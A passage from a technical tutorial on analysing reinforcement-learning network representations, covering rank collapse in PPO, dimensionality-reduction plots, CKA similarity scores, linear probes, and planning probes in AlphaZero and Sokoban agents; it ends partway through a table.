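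Not every agent goes through all three phases. On the game MsPacman, an agent trained at a learning rate of 0.0004 went through all three. On IceHockey, where most of the recorded play was little better than random, the agent stayed in phase 1. Tanh networks did not go through the final collapse.

The sweep of 12 learning rates shows why a single measurement of rank at the end of training is hard to interpret. Rank was low at both the lowest and highest learning rates, because the slowest networks were still in phase 1 and the fastest had already reached phase 3. The correlation between rank and return was strong among ReLU networks trained for a long time, only some of which reached phase 3.

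Gulcehre and colleagues tested whether rank could be used to choose a policy without running it. They picked the learning rate with either the highest effective rank or the fewest dead units, then measured the regret, the shortfall from the best available choice. After 2 million updates, the average regret was 0.24 for rank and 0.45 for dead units. After 20 million, it was 0.40 for rank and 0.25 for dead units. (In one sentence they define a regret of 1 as the best choice, but in their conclusions they treat lower values as better.) The better statistic thus depended on the length of training, and they consider both unreliable unless other factors are controlled.

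### Collapse in PPO policies

These experiments used networks that estimate values. Moalla and colleagues measured the approximate rank of the actor in PPO. It declined in five of six Atari games and in seven of eight settings in MuJoCo, a physics simulator (four tasks, each with ReLU and tanh networks). Performance collapsed in three of the Atari games and three of the MuJoCo tasks.

PPO makes several passes over each batch of experience before collecting another. More passes made the rank fall faster and the policy collapse sooner. In the Atari game Phoenix, the critic's rank was still high when the policy collapsed, so recording only the critic would not have shown the problem.

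At full collapse, every unit in the actor's last hidden layer is dead, which is why the failing agents described earlier gave the same action probabilities in every state. The action scores are Wh + b, where h is the layer's activations, so when h is zero only b remains. In the two-unit policy, both scores would be zero and the agent would push right half the time, even when the pole is falling left.

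Further training can't easily repair this. The dead units' incoming weights get no gradient, and neither do their outgoing weights, because their gradient is proportional to the unit's activation. Only b can still change, which alters the action probabilities without making them depend on the state. Moalla and colleagues separately tested the network's ability to learn by training saved copies of it to match the outputs of a random network. The error left after a fixed amount of training rose sharply around the time of the collapse.

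PPO guards against sudden changes by comparing an action's new probability in a state with its old one. Once the ratio passes a limit, that state's own updates stop pushing it further. But an update from one state also affects others. Suppose that only one unit is still alive in the last layer, with an activation of φ in state x and 3φ in state y. If an update from x raises the unit's weight to one action by δ and lowers its weight to another by δ, the gap between their scores changes by 2δφ in x and by 6δφ in y. Updates from x can therefore keep pushing the probabilities in y after y has passed its limit. If the activations in x and y were at right angles, changing the outgoing weights in response to x would not change the scores in y. As the rank collapses, more states share the same direction, and the safeguard stops working.

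The team then tried several ways of stabilising the networks. The most consistent was Proximal Feature Optimization (PFO), which penalises changes in the pre-activations since the agent collected the current batch. In Phoenix and NameThisGame, PFO raised the rank, reduced the number of dead units and eliminated the performance collapses across 15 runs per game. This is evidence that unstable activations contribute to the collapse, but it doesn't isolate the effect of rank, because PFO also changed the size of the pre-activations and the number of dead units.

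Higher rank was neither necessary nor sufficient for a good outcome. Sharing layers between the actor and critic lowered the rank to modest values in the same two games, but improved the worst runs. In Gravitar, where rewards are rare, the shared network's rank and performance both collapsed completely. Sharing also became harmful in Phoenix when the researchers hid 90% of the rewards. Resetting the optimiser's running averages raised the rank on Atari but did not reliably prevent collapse.

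### Between the extremes

The two sets of results are consistent if rank is informative mainly when it is extremely low. Moalla and colleagues found no significant correlation between rank and violations of PPO's limit while the rank was high. On Atari, the violations became severe at single-digit ranks, in runs where almost all of the layer's 512 units were dead. Gulcehre and colleagues found that performance was poor only when the effective rank was extremely low.

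A policy can still use all its actions when its last hidden layer varies along only one direction. Each action score is then a linear function of one number. With 18 actions, each of the 18 lines can be the highest over some range of that number, so the agent can choose every action in some state. That may be enough for a simple task, as it is for balancing a pole on a cart. If the layer doesn't vary at all, the policy can't respond to what it observes, whatever the output weights are.

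Centring separates these cases. A layer that outputs the same non-zero row in every state has an uncentred rank of 1 and a centred rank of 0, even if none of its units is dead. An uncentred rank of 1 is ambiguous, and the code used by Gulcehre and colleagues also returns 1 when every activation is zero. For tanh layers, Moalla and colleagues counted a unit as dead if its standard deviation across states was below 0.001, which catches units stuck at a constant value.

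Other summaries of a whole layer have similar limits in the ordinary range. In *Investigating the Properties of Neural Network Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Miahi and colleagues (2022) trained DQN agents to reach a goal in a maze, froze the layers up to and including the one under study, and trained a new value network on top of them for each of 173 goals. They compared 150 such representations using six properties, which included orthogonality, a measure similar to rank, but not rank itself. Orthogonality is one minus the average absolute cosine of the angle between the activations of two states. If all rows of H have the same length, the participation ratio is one divided by the average squared cosine over all pairs of rows, including each row with itself, so both measures fall when different states produce activations in similar directions.

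The representations that transferred best had medium orthogonality and were not at the extreme of any property. ReLU networks that scored similarly on a property often differed widely in how well they transferred. However, they transferred worse when states with similar values also had similar activations, a sign that the layer had specialised in its first goal. The effect was reversed with an activation function that turns each number into 20 mostly zero outputs. The best of those networks were the most specialised of their group, though still less specialised than any ReLU network. Wang and colleagues measured success on new goals, not how well a policy performs on the task it was trained for.

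The drone experiments by Qiu and colleagues give a more recent example. Under changing conditions, the ranking by effective rank (out of a possible 32) did not match the ranking by return:

| Units reset | Effective rank | Return |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8–10 | 58.1 |
| Dormant with small gradients | 7–8 | 72.6 |
| Dormant | 5–6 | 39.4 |

The agents with the lowest rank also had the lowest return, but those with the highest rank did not have the highest return. Qiu and colleagues suggest that noisy output from dormant units inflated the rank of the agents without resets. This is possible because, at their dormancy threshold of 0.5, a dormant unit's output can still vary, whereas a dead unit adds nothing to the rank. The example with singular values 100, 1, 1 and 1 shows how weak directions can raise a measure based on the plain sum. They did not test this explanation, but removing the dormant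 units' columns from the activation matrix and recomputing the rank would be an easy test.

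## Plotting layers and scoring their similarity

A layer's rank gives the number of directions its activations occupy, but not which states it places close together. To study that arrangement, researchers plot the recorded states as points or score how similarly two layers arrange the same states. Both methods are easy to over-interpret, because a layer's arrangement can come from its input.

### From hundreds of units to a picture

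Principal component analysis (PCA) plots each state's position along the two or three directions in which the activations vary most. These directions, called principal components, are the first singular directions of the centred activation matrix. For the four recorded states of the two-unit cart-pole policy, the first component is (h1 − h2)/√2, which accounts for 83% of the variance. Since h1 − h2 equals a + v, this axis orders the states by the quantity that decides the action. The second component is (h1 + h2 − 0.2)/√2 and depends only on the size of a + v, so the points form a V.

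A PCA plot can shrink the distance between two states but never increase it. States that are far apart in the plot are therefore far apart in the layer, but states that overlap may still differ in a direction the plot leaves out. Like rank, a PCA plot can change when the policy doesn't. If we make h1's activations 1,000 times smaller and its outgoing weight 1,000 times larger, the two states in which the policy pushes right merge into one spot.

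t-SNE (t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding) tries to keep neighbours together instead. It first turns the distance d between state i and each other state into a weight proportional to

exp(−d²/2σᵢ²)

where σᵢ is smaller in crowded parts of the layer, so that every state has about the same effective number of neighbours. It then moves points around the plot until similar weights, calculated there as 1/(1 + distance²), match the originals as closely as possible. A state 5σᵢ away has a weight of about 0.000004 and one 10σᵢ away has practically none, so the method barely distinguishes between far and very far. The gap between two groups on the plot is therefore a poor guide to the gap in the layer. Group sizes are unreliable too, because σᵢ adapts to the crowding.

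UMAP (uniform manifold approximation and projection) links each state to its nearest neighbours, 15 by default, and arranges the points so that linked states are close together and most others are apart. Researchers have used it to plot a cart-pole policy's activations as paths. UMAP has most of the same weaknesses as t-SNE, and its overall layout depends partly on the points' starting positions.

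| Method | What it preserves best | What it distorts or loses |
|---|---|---|
| PCA | Large differences along the directions of greatest variance | Differences in all other directions |
| t-SNE | Which states are close neighbours | Group sizes, crowding and distances between groups |
| UMAP | Which states are close neighbours | Crowding and distances between groups |

A group in a t-SNE or UMAP plot is more credible if it still appears when the random seed and neighbourhood size change. In a recording of consecutive time steps, a state's nearest neighbours are often the frames before and after it, so some groups may be pieces of a single episode. Keeping only states that are far apart in time reduces this problem. To compare checkpoints, researchers should fit one plot to all the recordings together, because separate plots have different axes.

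### Groups of states in Atari networks

*Graying the black box* (Zahavy, Ben Zrihem and Mannor, 2016) contains the most detailed early use of t-SNE on a Q-network. Zahavy and colleagues trained DQN agents on Breakout, Seaquest and Pacman and recorded the last hidden layer's activations in a matrix of 120,000 states by 512 units. They reduced it to 50 dimensions with PCA, applied t-SNE, and coloured the points by properties of the states. Clicking on a point showed the game screen for that state. They interpreted the groups of points by hand.

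In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy a wall of bricks. A good strategy is to dig a tunnel through one side so that the ball gets above the wall and bounces around there. The team found three groups of states in which the agent was digging a tunnel on the left, which differed in the ball's position and direction. Once the agent entered these groups, it stayed in them until it finished the tunnel, then moved to groups where the ball was above or below the remaining bricks. The team interpreted the digging phase as an option, which is a behaviour with its own starting and stopping conditions, roughly a sub-goal.

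In Seaquest, where a submarine shoots enemies and rescues divers, the main divisions corresponded to the oxygen level and whether the agent had picked up a diver. In Pacman, they corresponded to the number of bricks left to eat.

Much of this interpretation relied on features the researchers had designed. They wrote code to extract the ball's position, the number of missing bricks, the oxygen level and other facts from the game screens. Their "tunnel" feature checked for at least one clear column of bricks. They write that colouring and filtering by such features showed patterns "that cannot be seen otherwise". Some of the colours came from the agent itself, such as its value estimates, and the arrows between groups came from the recorded order of the states. The researchers also decided where a group ended and what to call it, although the activations determined which states were neighbours.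 If the network had grouped states by something they hadn't thought to code, they could have found it only by looking through the screens.

The team drew some conclusions from sources other than the layer. They used a histogram of collection times to show that the Pacman agent collected its four bonus bricks in a fixed order. They inferred that the Seaquest agent sometimes mistook divers for enemies from saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect the value estimates.

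The study also did not compare the trained network with an untrained one. Oxygen bars and missing bricks are visible on the screen, so a network with random weights might separate some of the same states. It is harder to explain this way the group of states in which an emulator bug let the ball through before the tunnel was complete. The network gave these states values as high as those of the other tunnel states, and Zahavy and colleagues take this as evidence that the network had learned about the game's dynamics as well as its pixels. They also claim that such groupings explain DQN's success, but they did not compare successful agents with unsuccessful ones.

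The plots were useful for debugging. At the start of a game, the past frames in DQN's input are blank. In the plots, these starting states formed separate groups with wrong value estimates, so the team suggested repeating the first frame instead of using blanks.

### Order in an untrained network

McInroe and colleagues did include an untrained network, and the result changes how to interpret their plots. Their agents controlled a simulated Kuka robot arm, choosing 40 times per episode between six small movements and staying still. The reward was a small negative number that approached zero as the gripper neared the object, and a large positive number when the gripper lifted it.

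Instead of camera images, some agents received codes from an autoencoder, a network trained to compress and reconstruct images. The team had trained it on 10,000 images collected by an agent acting at random. The image policies had three convolutional layers and a dense layer, and the code policies had two dense layers. Both ended in a 64-unit layer shared by the actor and the critic.

The team recorded this last shared layer over three successful episodes, at most 120 states. They plotted the first three principal components and coloured each point by its reward. States with similar rewards lay close together in both trained policies, but not in the untrained image policy. The untrained code policy, whose weights were completely random, showed this grouping nearly as strongly as the trained one. The grouping also appeared with four different ways of initializing the random weights.

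Most of the order in the code policy therefore can't come from training. The codes already had it, and a random layer tends to preserve it. If a layer has D units and its weights are independent with mean zero and variance 1/D, the squared distance between two states' pre-activations equals, on average, the squared distance between their inputs. The rectifier changes this distance, but similar inputs still give similar activations.

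The cart-pole example shows the same effect. An untrained unit with weights 0.7 and 0.4 gives the four states pre-activations of 0.15, −0.15, 0.10 and −0.10. These values put the states in the same order as the trained unit's 0.3, −0.3, 0.1 and −0.1.

Colouring by reward makes such order easy to find. In a successful episode, the gripper generally gets closer to the object, so the reward tends to rise with time. Successive images also look alike. Any layer that keeps successive states close together is therefore likely to show a smooth change of colour.

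An untrained control repeats the measurement on a network of the same shape with random weights, using the same states and input normalisation. The control works best with several random networks and a numerical score instead of visual judgement, such as how well a state's nearest neighbours predict its reward. Only the difference between the trained and untrained results can be credited to training. For the Kuka image policies the difference was visible, so training did organise that layer. McInroe and colleagues also fed random numbers to both policies, but that control shows how a layer responds to unstructured input, not what training adds.

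### Does learning need an organised layer?

McInroe and colleagues go further than their design supports when they conclude that a well-organised internal representation is a prerequisite for learning to choose good actions. When the object was always in the same place, the image policy's plot became tidier between episodes 5,000 and 10,000, and the agent started to make real progress after episode 5,000. Because the snapshots are 5,000 episodes apart, we can't tell which change came first.

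The code policies were organised from the start and learned faster, but they differed from the image policies in both input and architecture. Organisation also did not ensure reliable success. When the object's position and orientation were random, the code policies still had orderly plots but lifted the object only about 40% of the time.

A better test would keep the architecture and information the same and change only the order. For example, the researchers could pass the codes through a fixed, reversible scrambling that separates similar states, then see whether the agent learns more slowly.

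The image policy for randomly placed objects did worse, and the agent never made meaningful progress. By episode 5,000 all the policy's points had collapsed to one, and they were still there at episode 20,000. PCA orders its components by variance, so if the first three are constant, all the others are too. The layer was therefore giving the same output for every recorded state, which is complete rank collapse. Because PCA subtracts the mean, the plot can't show whether that output was all zeros or some other constant.

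The team blames a poor initial representation, but the image policy for the fixed object also started with a disorganised layer, which became organised during training. The poor start therefore can't be the whole explanation. The experiment did not vary other possible causes, such as the learning rate.

Halvagal, Lee and Chung (2026) made a more controlled comparison in *Task-Induced Representational Invariances Depend on Learning Objective in Deep RL*. They trained a DQN network and a PPO network with identical hidden layers until both reliably solved a maze. Before and after training, they recorded the activations at every position in the maze and calculated the cosine similarity between pairs of centred activation rows.

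In DQN, similarity was high between positions with equivalent roles in the maze, such as mirror-image dead ends equally far from the goal, while in PPO it was high between positions with the same best action. A third agent, which learned values like DQN but trained on fresh experience like PPO, showed the same pattern as DQN. This suggests that the difference came from what the networks were trained to predict, not from how they collected data.

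A layer can therefore be well organised in one respect and not in another. The characteristic patterns also appeared before performance peaked, which fits the idea that organisation comes early. But performance may already have improved a good deal before the patterns appeared, and even a clear order in time wouldn't show that one depends on the other.

### Centred kernel alignment

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) scores how similarly two layers arrange the same states. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed it for comparing neural networks. Let X and Y be two activation matrices with each unit's mean subtracted. They may have different numbers of columns, but row n must come from the same state in both. The linear version is

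CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. In code:

```python
def linear_cka(X, Y):
    X = X - X.mean(axis=0)
    Y = Y - Y.mean(axis=0)
    size = np.linalg.norm
    return size(Y.T @ X)**2 / (size(X.T @ X) * size(Y.T @ Y))
```

The numerator can also be calculated by taking the dot product of every pair of rows in each layer, multiplying the two layers' values for each pair, and adding up the results. Each dot product measures how similar the layer makes two states, so CKA is high when the same pairs of states are similar in both layers. It ranges from 0 to 1 and is undefined if either layer gives the same activations for every state.

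CKA does not change if we rotate either layer's activations, reorder its units, or multiply all its activations by the same number. This is useful because two networks trained from different random seeds may have corresponding units in different positions. However, CKA does not measure how the next layer uses the units. For example, swapping the units in the two-unit policy makes it push the cart the wrong way, but its activations still have a CKA of 1 with the original's.

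Kornblith and colleagues prove that a similarity score that ignores every reversible linear change is useless when a layer has at least as many units as there are recorded examples, because any two such layers of full rank get the same score against a third. A score for layers this wide should therefore not ignore all such changes, even though the next layer could undo them.

In a test on ten image classifiers that differed only in their random starting weights, CKA was used to find the most similar layer in one network for each layer in another. It picked the corresponding layer 99.3% of the time, compared with 45.4% for linear regression, the best of the older methods. CKA also revealed wasted layers in a network made eight times deeper by repeating layers, where more than half of the layers were very similar to the last one. Simple classifiers trained on each layer confirmed this, as their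 accuracy stopped improving less than halfway through the network.

Researchers can also use CKA to compare checkpoints layer by layer on a fixed set of inputs. *PRISM* (2026) did this for language models before and after reinforcement learning and found CKA above 0.998 in all three models tested. *Population-size-Aware Policy Optimization for Mean-Field Games* (2023) used the same approach on randomly sampled states to compare policies for games with different numbers of agents. Two policies can score near 1 and still act differently, because CKA gives most weight to the directions in which activations vary most. A small change in another direction may hardly affect CKA even if the action scores are sensitive to it.

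A low score between agents trained from different seeds is also ambiguous, because agreement between their representations can depend on which policies the agents learned (*From Plato to Aristotle*, 2026).

### Changing the score without changing the function

CKA can also change a lot while the network's behaviour stays the same. If we scale the unused unit h3 up to 1,000 × ReLU(v) and add it to the two-unit policy, CKA between the old and new layers is only 0.46 on the four recorded states.

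Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, studied this problem mathematically and in image classifiers. They proved that moving some of a layer's points far enough in one direction can make its CKA with the original layer very low. If the next layer ignores that direction, the network's output doesn't change.

Even one point can be enough. As a single state moves further away, CKA approaches

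(√P / (N − 1)) × (squared length of that state's original row / average squared length)

where N is the number of states, P is the participation ratio of the original layer, and the rows are centred. For a state of average length in a layer with a participation ratio of 10, recorded on 1,000 states, the limit is about 0.003. The distance may have to be very large. Still, one unusual state in a rollout, such as a crash that produces huge activations, could noticeably affect the score.

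In another experiment, the team trained a classifier to reach chosen CKA values between its own layers while keeping its outputs as close as possible to the original ones:

| Target | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original network | 85.9% |
| High CKA between the first and last layers | 85.4% |
| High CKA between all layers | 85.5% |
| Low CKA between all layers | 85.4% |

They could even make the grid of scores resemble a Christmas tree or a carrot while keeping the network's accuracy similar. A PCA plot showed that the network with high CKA between all layers had met the target by moving many points from one class far away from the rest. Plotting a layer before trusting its score is an easy way to catch this.

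These networks were trained to manipulate CKA, so the experiment doesn't show how often ordinary training has the same effect. Davari and colleagues say they don't mean to discredit CKA, and that some of the problematic changes may not occur in many applications. They recommend using several similarity measures and being especially careful with networks whose training procedure is unknown.

### What to compare a score with

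CKA, like a plot, needs an untrained control. *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, by Cui, Kumar and colleagues, reports a CKA of 0.99 on 20 images between the first layers of two image classifiers with random weights. Images that were similar as inputs stayed similar in both networks. A trained classifier and a version retrained on a related dataset scored only 0.95. Cui and colleagues correct for input similarity by estimating how much of each layer's pairwise similarities it predicts and subtracting that part. This lowered the scores to 0.43 for the random pair and 0.72 for the trained pair.

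Chance agreement is a separate problem. If we shuffle the rows of one matrix, so that they no longer correspond to the rows of the other, the average CKA is

√(P₁P₂) / (N − 1)

where P₁ and P₂ are the participation ratios of the two centred layers. *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?* (2026) gives this formula in an analysis of game-playing agents. If both ratios are 20, the chance level is 0.20 with 100 states and 0.02 with 1,000. A layer that uses more dimensions can therefore get a higher score for that reason alone. On the game Fruitbot, one image encoder's raw score was 3.44 times another's, but only 1.14 times after dividing each by its chance level.

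In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) calibrate a score by shuffling the rows many times and counting the score as zero if it is no higher than shuffled data would typically produce. They also warn against reporting only the best match among many pairs of layers, because the highest of many chance scores is larger than a typical one. A study that reports the best match should also find the best match in each shuffled version.

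Shuffling individual rows is not an adequate baseline for rollouts, because successive states are correlated. The Procgen analysis tested a CKA comparison between an encoder's activations on training levels and on new levels. CKA was not a valid measure here because the rows came from different observations, yet the scores were far above those for shuffled rows. Two sets of training levels gave the same result when their time steps matched, so the score reflected how far each episode had progressed, not whether the levels were familiar. A better baseline pairs whole episodes with other episodes at the same time steps, so that the chance level includes any agreement due to timing.

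## Finding named information in a layer: probes and sparse features

A CKA score near 1 means that two layers have similar representations, but it doesn't identify what either layer encodes. To find out whether a layer encodes a particular fact, such as the pole's angle, researchers train a small model called a probe to predict that fact from the layer's activations. A probe can only find facts that researchers have labeled. A sparse autoencoder instead splits the activations into features without using labels, and researchers name the features afterwards.

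### Fitting a linear probe

Most probes are linear, and fitting one takes five steps:

1. Label every recorded state with the property. In a simulator the true value is usually available.
2. Put some whole episodes aside for testing. Successive states are so alike that a random split of the rows would put near-copies of the training states in the test set.
3. Fit a weighted sum of the activations, w·h + b, to the labels in the training episodes. For a yes-or-no property, turn the sum z into a probability with 1/(1 + e^(−z)).
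4. Score the predictions on the test episodes. For a quantity, the usual score is r² = 1 − (sum of squared errors)/(sum of squared deviations from the mean). It is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always predicting the mean.
5. Repeat for each layer and plot the score against depth.

This function does steps 2 to 4, averaged over five splits:

```python
from sklearn.linear_model import Ridge
from sklearn.model_selection import GroupShuffleSplit
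from sklearn.pipeline import make_pipeline
from sklearn.preprocessing import StandardScaler

def probe_r2(H, y, episode):
    splits = GroupShuffleSplit(n_splits=5, test_size=0.3, random_state=0)
    scores = []
    for train, test in splits.split(H, y, groups=episode):
        probe = make_pipeline(StandardScaler(), Ridge(alpha=1.0))
        probe.fit(H[train], y[train])
        scores.append(probe.score(H[test], y[test]))
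    return np.mean(scores)
```

`episode` holds the episode number of each row, and `Ridge` is linear regression with a penalty on large weights.

For the two-unit cart-pole policy, we can work out the best linear fits by hand. Four states are too few to hold any out, so these are fits and not test scores:

| Property | r² from the observation (a, v) | r² from the hidden layer (h1, h2) |
|---|---|---|
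| a + v | 1 | 1 |
| Angle a | 1 | 0.5 |
| Size of a + v, ignoring its sign | 0 | 1 |

The absolute value of a + v equals h1 + h2, but no weighted sum of a and v can produce it, because it is the same for a lean to the left and an equal lean to the right. So the score for this property rises from 0 to 1 even though the hidden layer has no information that the observation lacks. A rising curve means that the network has put a property into a form that a linear probe can read, while a falling curve means that it has either discarded the property, as this policy discards the angle, or encoded it in a form that the probe can't read.

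Neither curve shows that the policy uses the fact. For example, the unused unit h3 would raise the angle's score to 1 on these states.

### Controls for a probe

A probe's score means little without the score of the same kind of probe on the raw observation. If the angle being probed for is one of the network's inputs, a perfect score in the first hidden layer doesn't show that the network learned to compute it. An untrained network is a useful second control, because a few hundred random rectifiers compute many nonlinear functions of the input, which a linear probe can combine.

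The probe itself may also be doing the work, since a flexible one can learn a property from any layer that still distinguishes the states. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a way to measure this. They trained probes on ELMo, a language network, to label each word in a sentence as a noun, verb and so on. In their control task, each word in the vocabulary got a random label that stayed the same in every sentence. A probe can predict these labels in new sentences only by recognising the word and memorising its label. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real labels minus the accuracy on the random ones:

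| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The largest probe was hardly more accurate than the linear one, but it memorised far more. Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that this is because words are easier to recognise from the first layer.

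*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises the design of the control task. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but that task always gives it the same label, so the ideal probe for it only memorises each word's label. A selectivity of 26 therefore has no meaning on its own, but it is still useful for comparing two probes on the same task.

For a policy, the random labels must be assigned to something that recurs, such as a grid square, an object or a time step. If every recorded state gets its own random label, no probe can predict the labels in new episodes, so the control always scores at chance.

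*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts control tasks to positions in a language model's chain of reasoning. One control gives all states at a position the same random label. Another shuffles the real labels among the states at each position, which preserves any link between position and label but breaks the link with everything else. The shuffled control would suit a probe for whether a robot gripper is holding its object, because the gripper usually holds the object late in an episode and a probe could predict this well from any layer that encodes elapsed time. A probe that scores no better than the shuffled control is using only elapsed time.

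### Chess concepts in AlphaZero

DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without human games. It combines a neural network with a search through possible moves. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) probed only the network, not the search, in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*. The network has 20 blocks of layers, each with 8 × 8 × 256 = 16,384 outputs, followed by one branch for move probabilities and another for the expected result.

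Many of the concepts they probed came from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine that scores a position for material, mobility, king safety, threats and other qualities, then computes a total. The team added 116 simpler concepts, such as forks, pins and contested files. They fitted a probe for every concept, block and training checkpoint, using up to 100,000 positions from human games, and tested the probes for numerical concepts on another 30,000. They split the data by position rather than by game, but they drew from 100,000 games, so few test positions would have been next to a training position. Because they used human games at every checkpoint, changes in the scores had to come from the network.

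Early in training, probes could barely predict Stockfish's total score from the network's activations. Their r² started to rise after 16,000 training steps and levelled off at 128,000. From 64,000 steps onwards, r² after ten blocks was above 0.75. For many other concepts, r² began to rise at around 32,000 steps, when the network's choice of opening moves was also changing quickly. A second training run gave similar results.

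The concepts also became readable at different depths. Scores for check, threats and possible captures of the opponent's queen rose over the first few blocks. The score for whether the opponent threatened checkmate rose through the whole network, which the team interprets as at least one move of lookahead without any search. Such a rise is partly due to the architecture, because each filter covers only 3 by 3 squares and the network needs several layers to connect a bishop with a piece at the far end of its diagonal.

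In well-trained networks, the scores for threats, material and imbalance peaked at an early block and then fell sharply. Later blocks may have used these quantities and then dropped them, or encoded them nonlinearly. Recording only the last hidden layer, as Zahavy and colleagues did for Atari, would miss these quantities.

The team used two controls: a probe on the network's input and a probe trained to predict random numbers. They drew the numbers separately for each position, so the second control can detect overfitting but can't measure memorisation as Hewitt and Liang's control tasks do.

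The input control was affected by the way the team fitted the probes. For numerical concepts, they minimised

(1/N) Σₙ (w·hₙ + b − yₙ)² + λ Σᵢ |wᵢ|

plus a small penalty on b. The second term pushes most of the weights to zero. The difference between the two players' piece counts is a weighted sum of the inputs, so an unrestricted linear probe would find it before any training. The sparse probe found it only after training, because the penalty stopped it from using enough of the board. A score above the input's can therefore mean that the network has gathered scattered information into fewer units.

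In the 12 positions where the probe's score for White most exceeded Stockfish's, White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish's score can omit such captures because its search handles them, while AlphaZero's network seems to account for them immediately.

McGrath and colleagues stress that they measured correlation and that a probe may detect something that accompanies a concept instead of the concept itself. Often, no change to the position can remove one without the other. For example, if a queen is shielding its king from attack, moving the queen out of danger puts the king in check.

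Their probes were also limited to concepts that a program could already compute. A follow-up, *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), searched AlphaZero's activations for concepts without human labels, checked that another AI agent could learn them, and turned them into puzzles for four leading grandmasters.

### Plans in Sokoban agents

Researchers have also used Sokoban to test whether agents use the information that probes find. In this puzzle game, the player pushes boxes onto targets but can't pull them, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studied an agent that had learned to play well without a built-in model of the game. Its network, a design called DRC, has three recurrent convolutional layers that run three times per move. Each layer has 32 channels at every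 square of an 8 by 8 board.

If such an agent plans, its activations at a square might encode what will happen there. The team trained probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Each label was up, down, left, right or never, based on what the agent did later in the episode. A probe reading one square had only 160 weights. Training used 3,000 episodes, and testing used 1,000 episodes from different levels.

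Most squares have the label "never", so a probe could be highly accurate by always predicting it. The team therefore used the F1 score,

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

where precision is the share of predictions of a value that are correct, and recall is the share of its real occurrences that the probe finds. Averaging their F1 scores over the five values gives:

| Probe input | Agent's direction | Box's direction |
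|---|---|---|
| Observation, one square | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| Layer 2, one square | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Observation, 3 by 3 squares | 0.46 | 0.52 |
| Layer 2, 3 by 3 squares | 0.89 | 0.95 |

The observation is a weak baseline here because each square of it describes only that square, while the recurrent layers bring in information from the rest of the board. The training checkpoints are a better control. Scores rose during the first 50 million of 250 million training steps, mostly near the start, so the architecture alone doesn't explain them. Scores also improved when the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps before its first move, as expected if it was refining a plan.

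To test whether the agent used this information, Bush and colleagues added a probe's weight vector for one value to the activations at a square:

h′ = h + wₖ

They built levels with a short and a long route, where the agent normally took the short one. They added the vector for "never" along the short route and a direction vector at the start of the long one. The intervention succeeded if the agent then solved the level by the long route. As a control, they used random vectors of similar length:

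| Layer | Agent's route, probe vectors | Agent's route, random vectors | Box's route, probe vectors | Box's route, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random vectors often worked too, and their success rates on the agent's route had standard deviations above 30 points. Pushing an agent off its best route may not take much precision. A harder test used 200 levels that the agent always failed unless it had extra time before moving. With the right vectors, it solved some of them without it. This is stronger evidence that the activations hold a plan the agent acts on, because random interference is unlikely to improve its play.

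Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained their own DRC agent and tested it on difficult levels instead of handmade ones. They made the smallest change to the activations that raised a probe's score p·h to a chosen level α:

h′ = h + p × max(0, α − p·h) / ‖p‖²

For directions, they also set the scores of the other values to zero. They then measured how often the agent's behaviour changed to match:

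| Property | Probe F1 | Causal effect, average | Causal effect, best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box's direction | 86.4% | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Agent's direction | 72.3% | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Next box | 74.2% | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Next target | 54.3% | 4.6% | 13.2% |

For box moves, the best case counts a success if any of three alternative directions works without an obviously losing push. The next box was easier to read from the activations than the agent's direction, but changing that information rarely affected play. This doesn't prove that the agent ignores it, because the researchers changed the activations only at the current square, and those for the rest of the board still encoded the old plan.

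*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) found another reason for the low figure for the agent's direction. The researchers inspected all 96 channels by hand and found that single channels held much of the plan. For example, one channel had high activations at the squares from which the agent would push a box right, so no probe was needed to read that part of the plan. Changing the agent-movement channels redirected the agent in 53.2% of cases, compared with 86.3% for the box-movement channels. The agent-movement channels affect the action only when the agent isn't pushing a box, but the test also included moves when it was pushing one.

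The team also repeatedly erased what channels had stored from earlier steps. Doing this to the 59 channels that held paths reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%. Erasing 37 of those channels, chosen at random, reduced it by 41.3%, while erasing the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%. Four more networks trained from different seeds had similar channels.

### Why one unit can carry several features

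The Sokoban channels are unusually easy to read, but 29 of the 96 still combined several directions, and the researchers could identify no pattern in 21. A unit that responds to several unrelated things is called polysemantic. The leading explanation is superposition, which *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) describes as a hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, a network represents more features than it has units by giving each feature its own direction in the layer and letting the directions overlap.

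Suppose that a submarine game has three features to store in two ReLU units:

| Situation | h1 | h2 |
|---|---|---|
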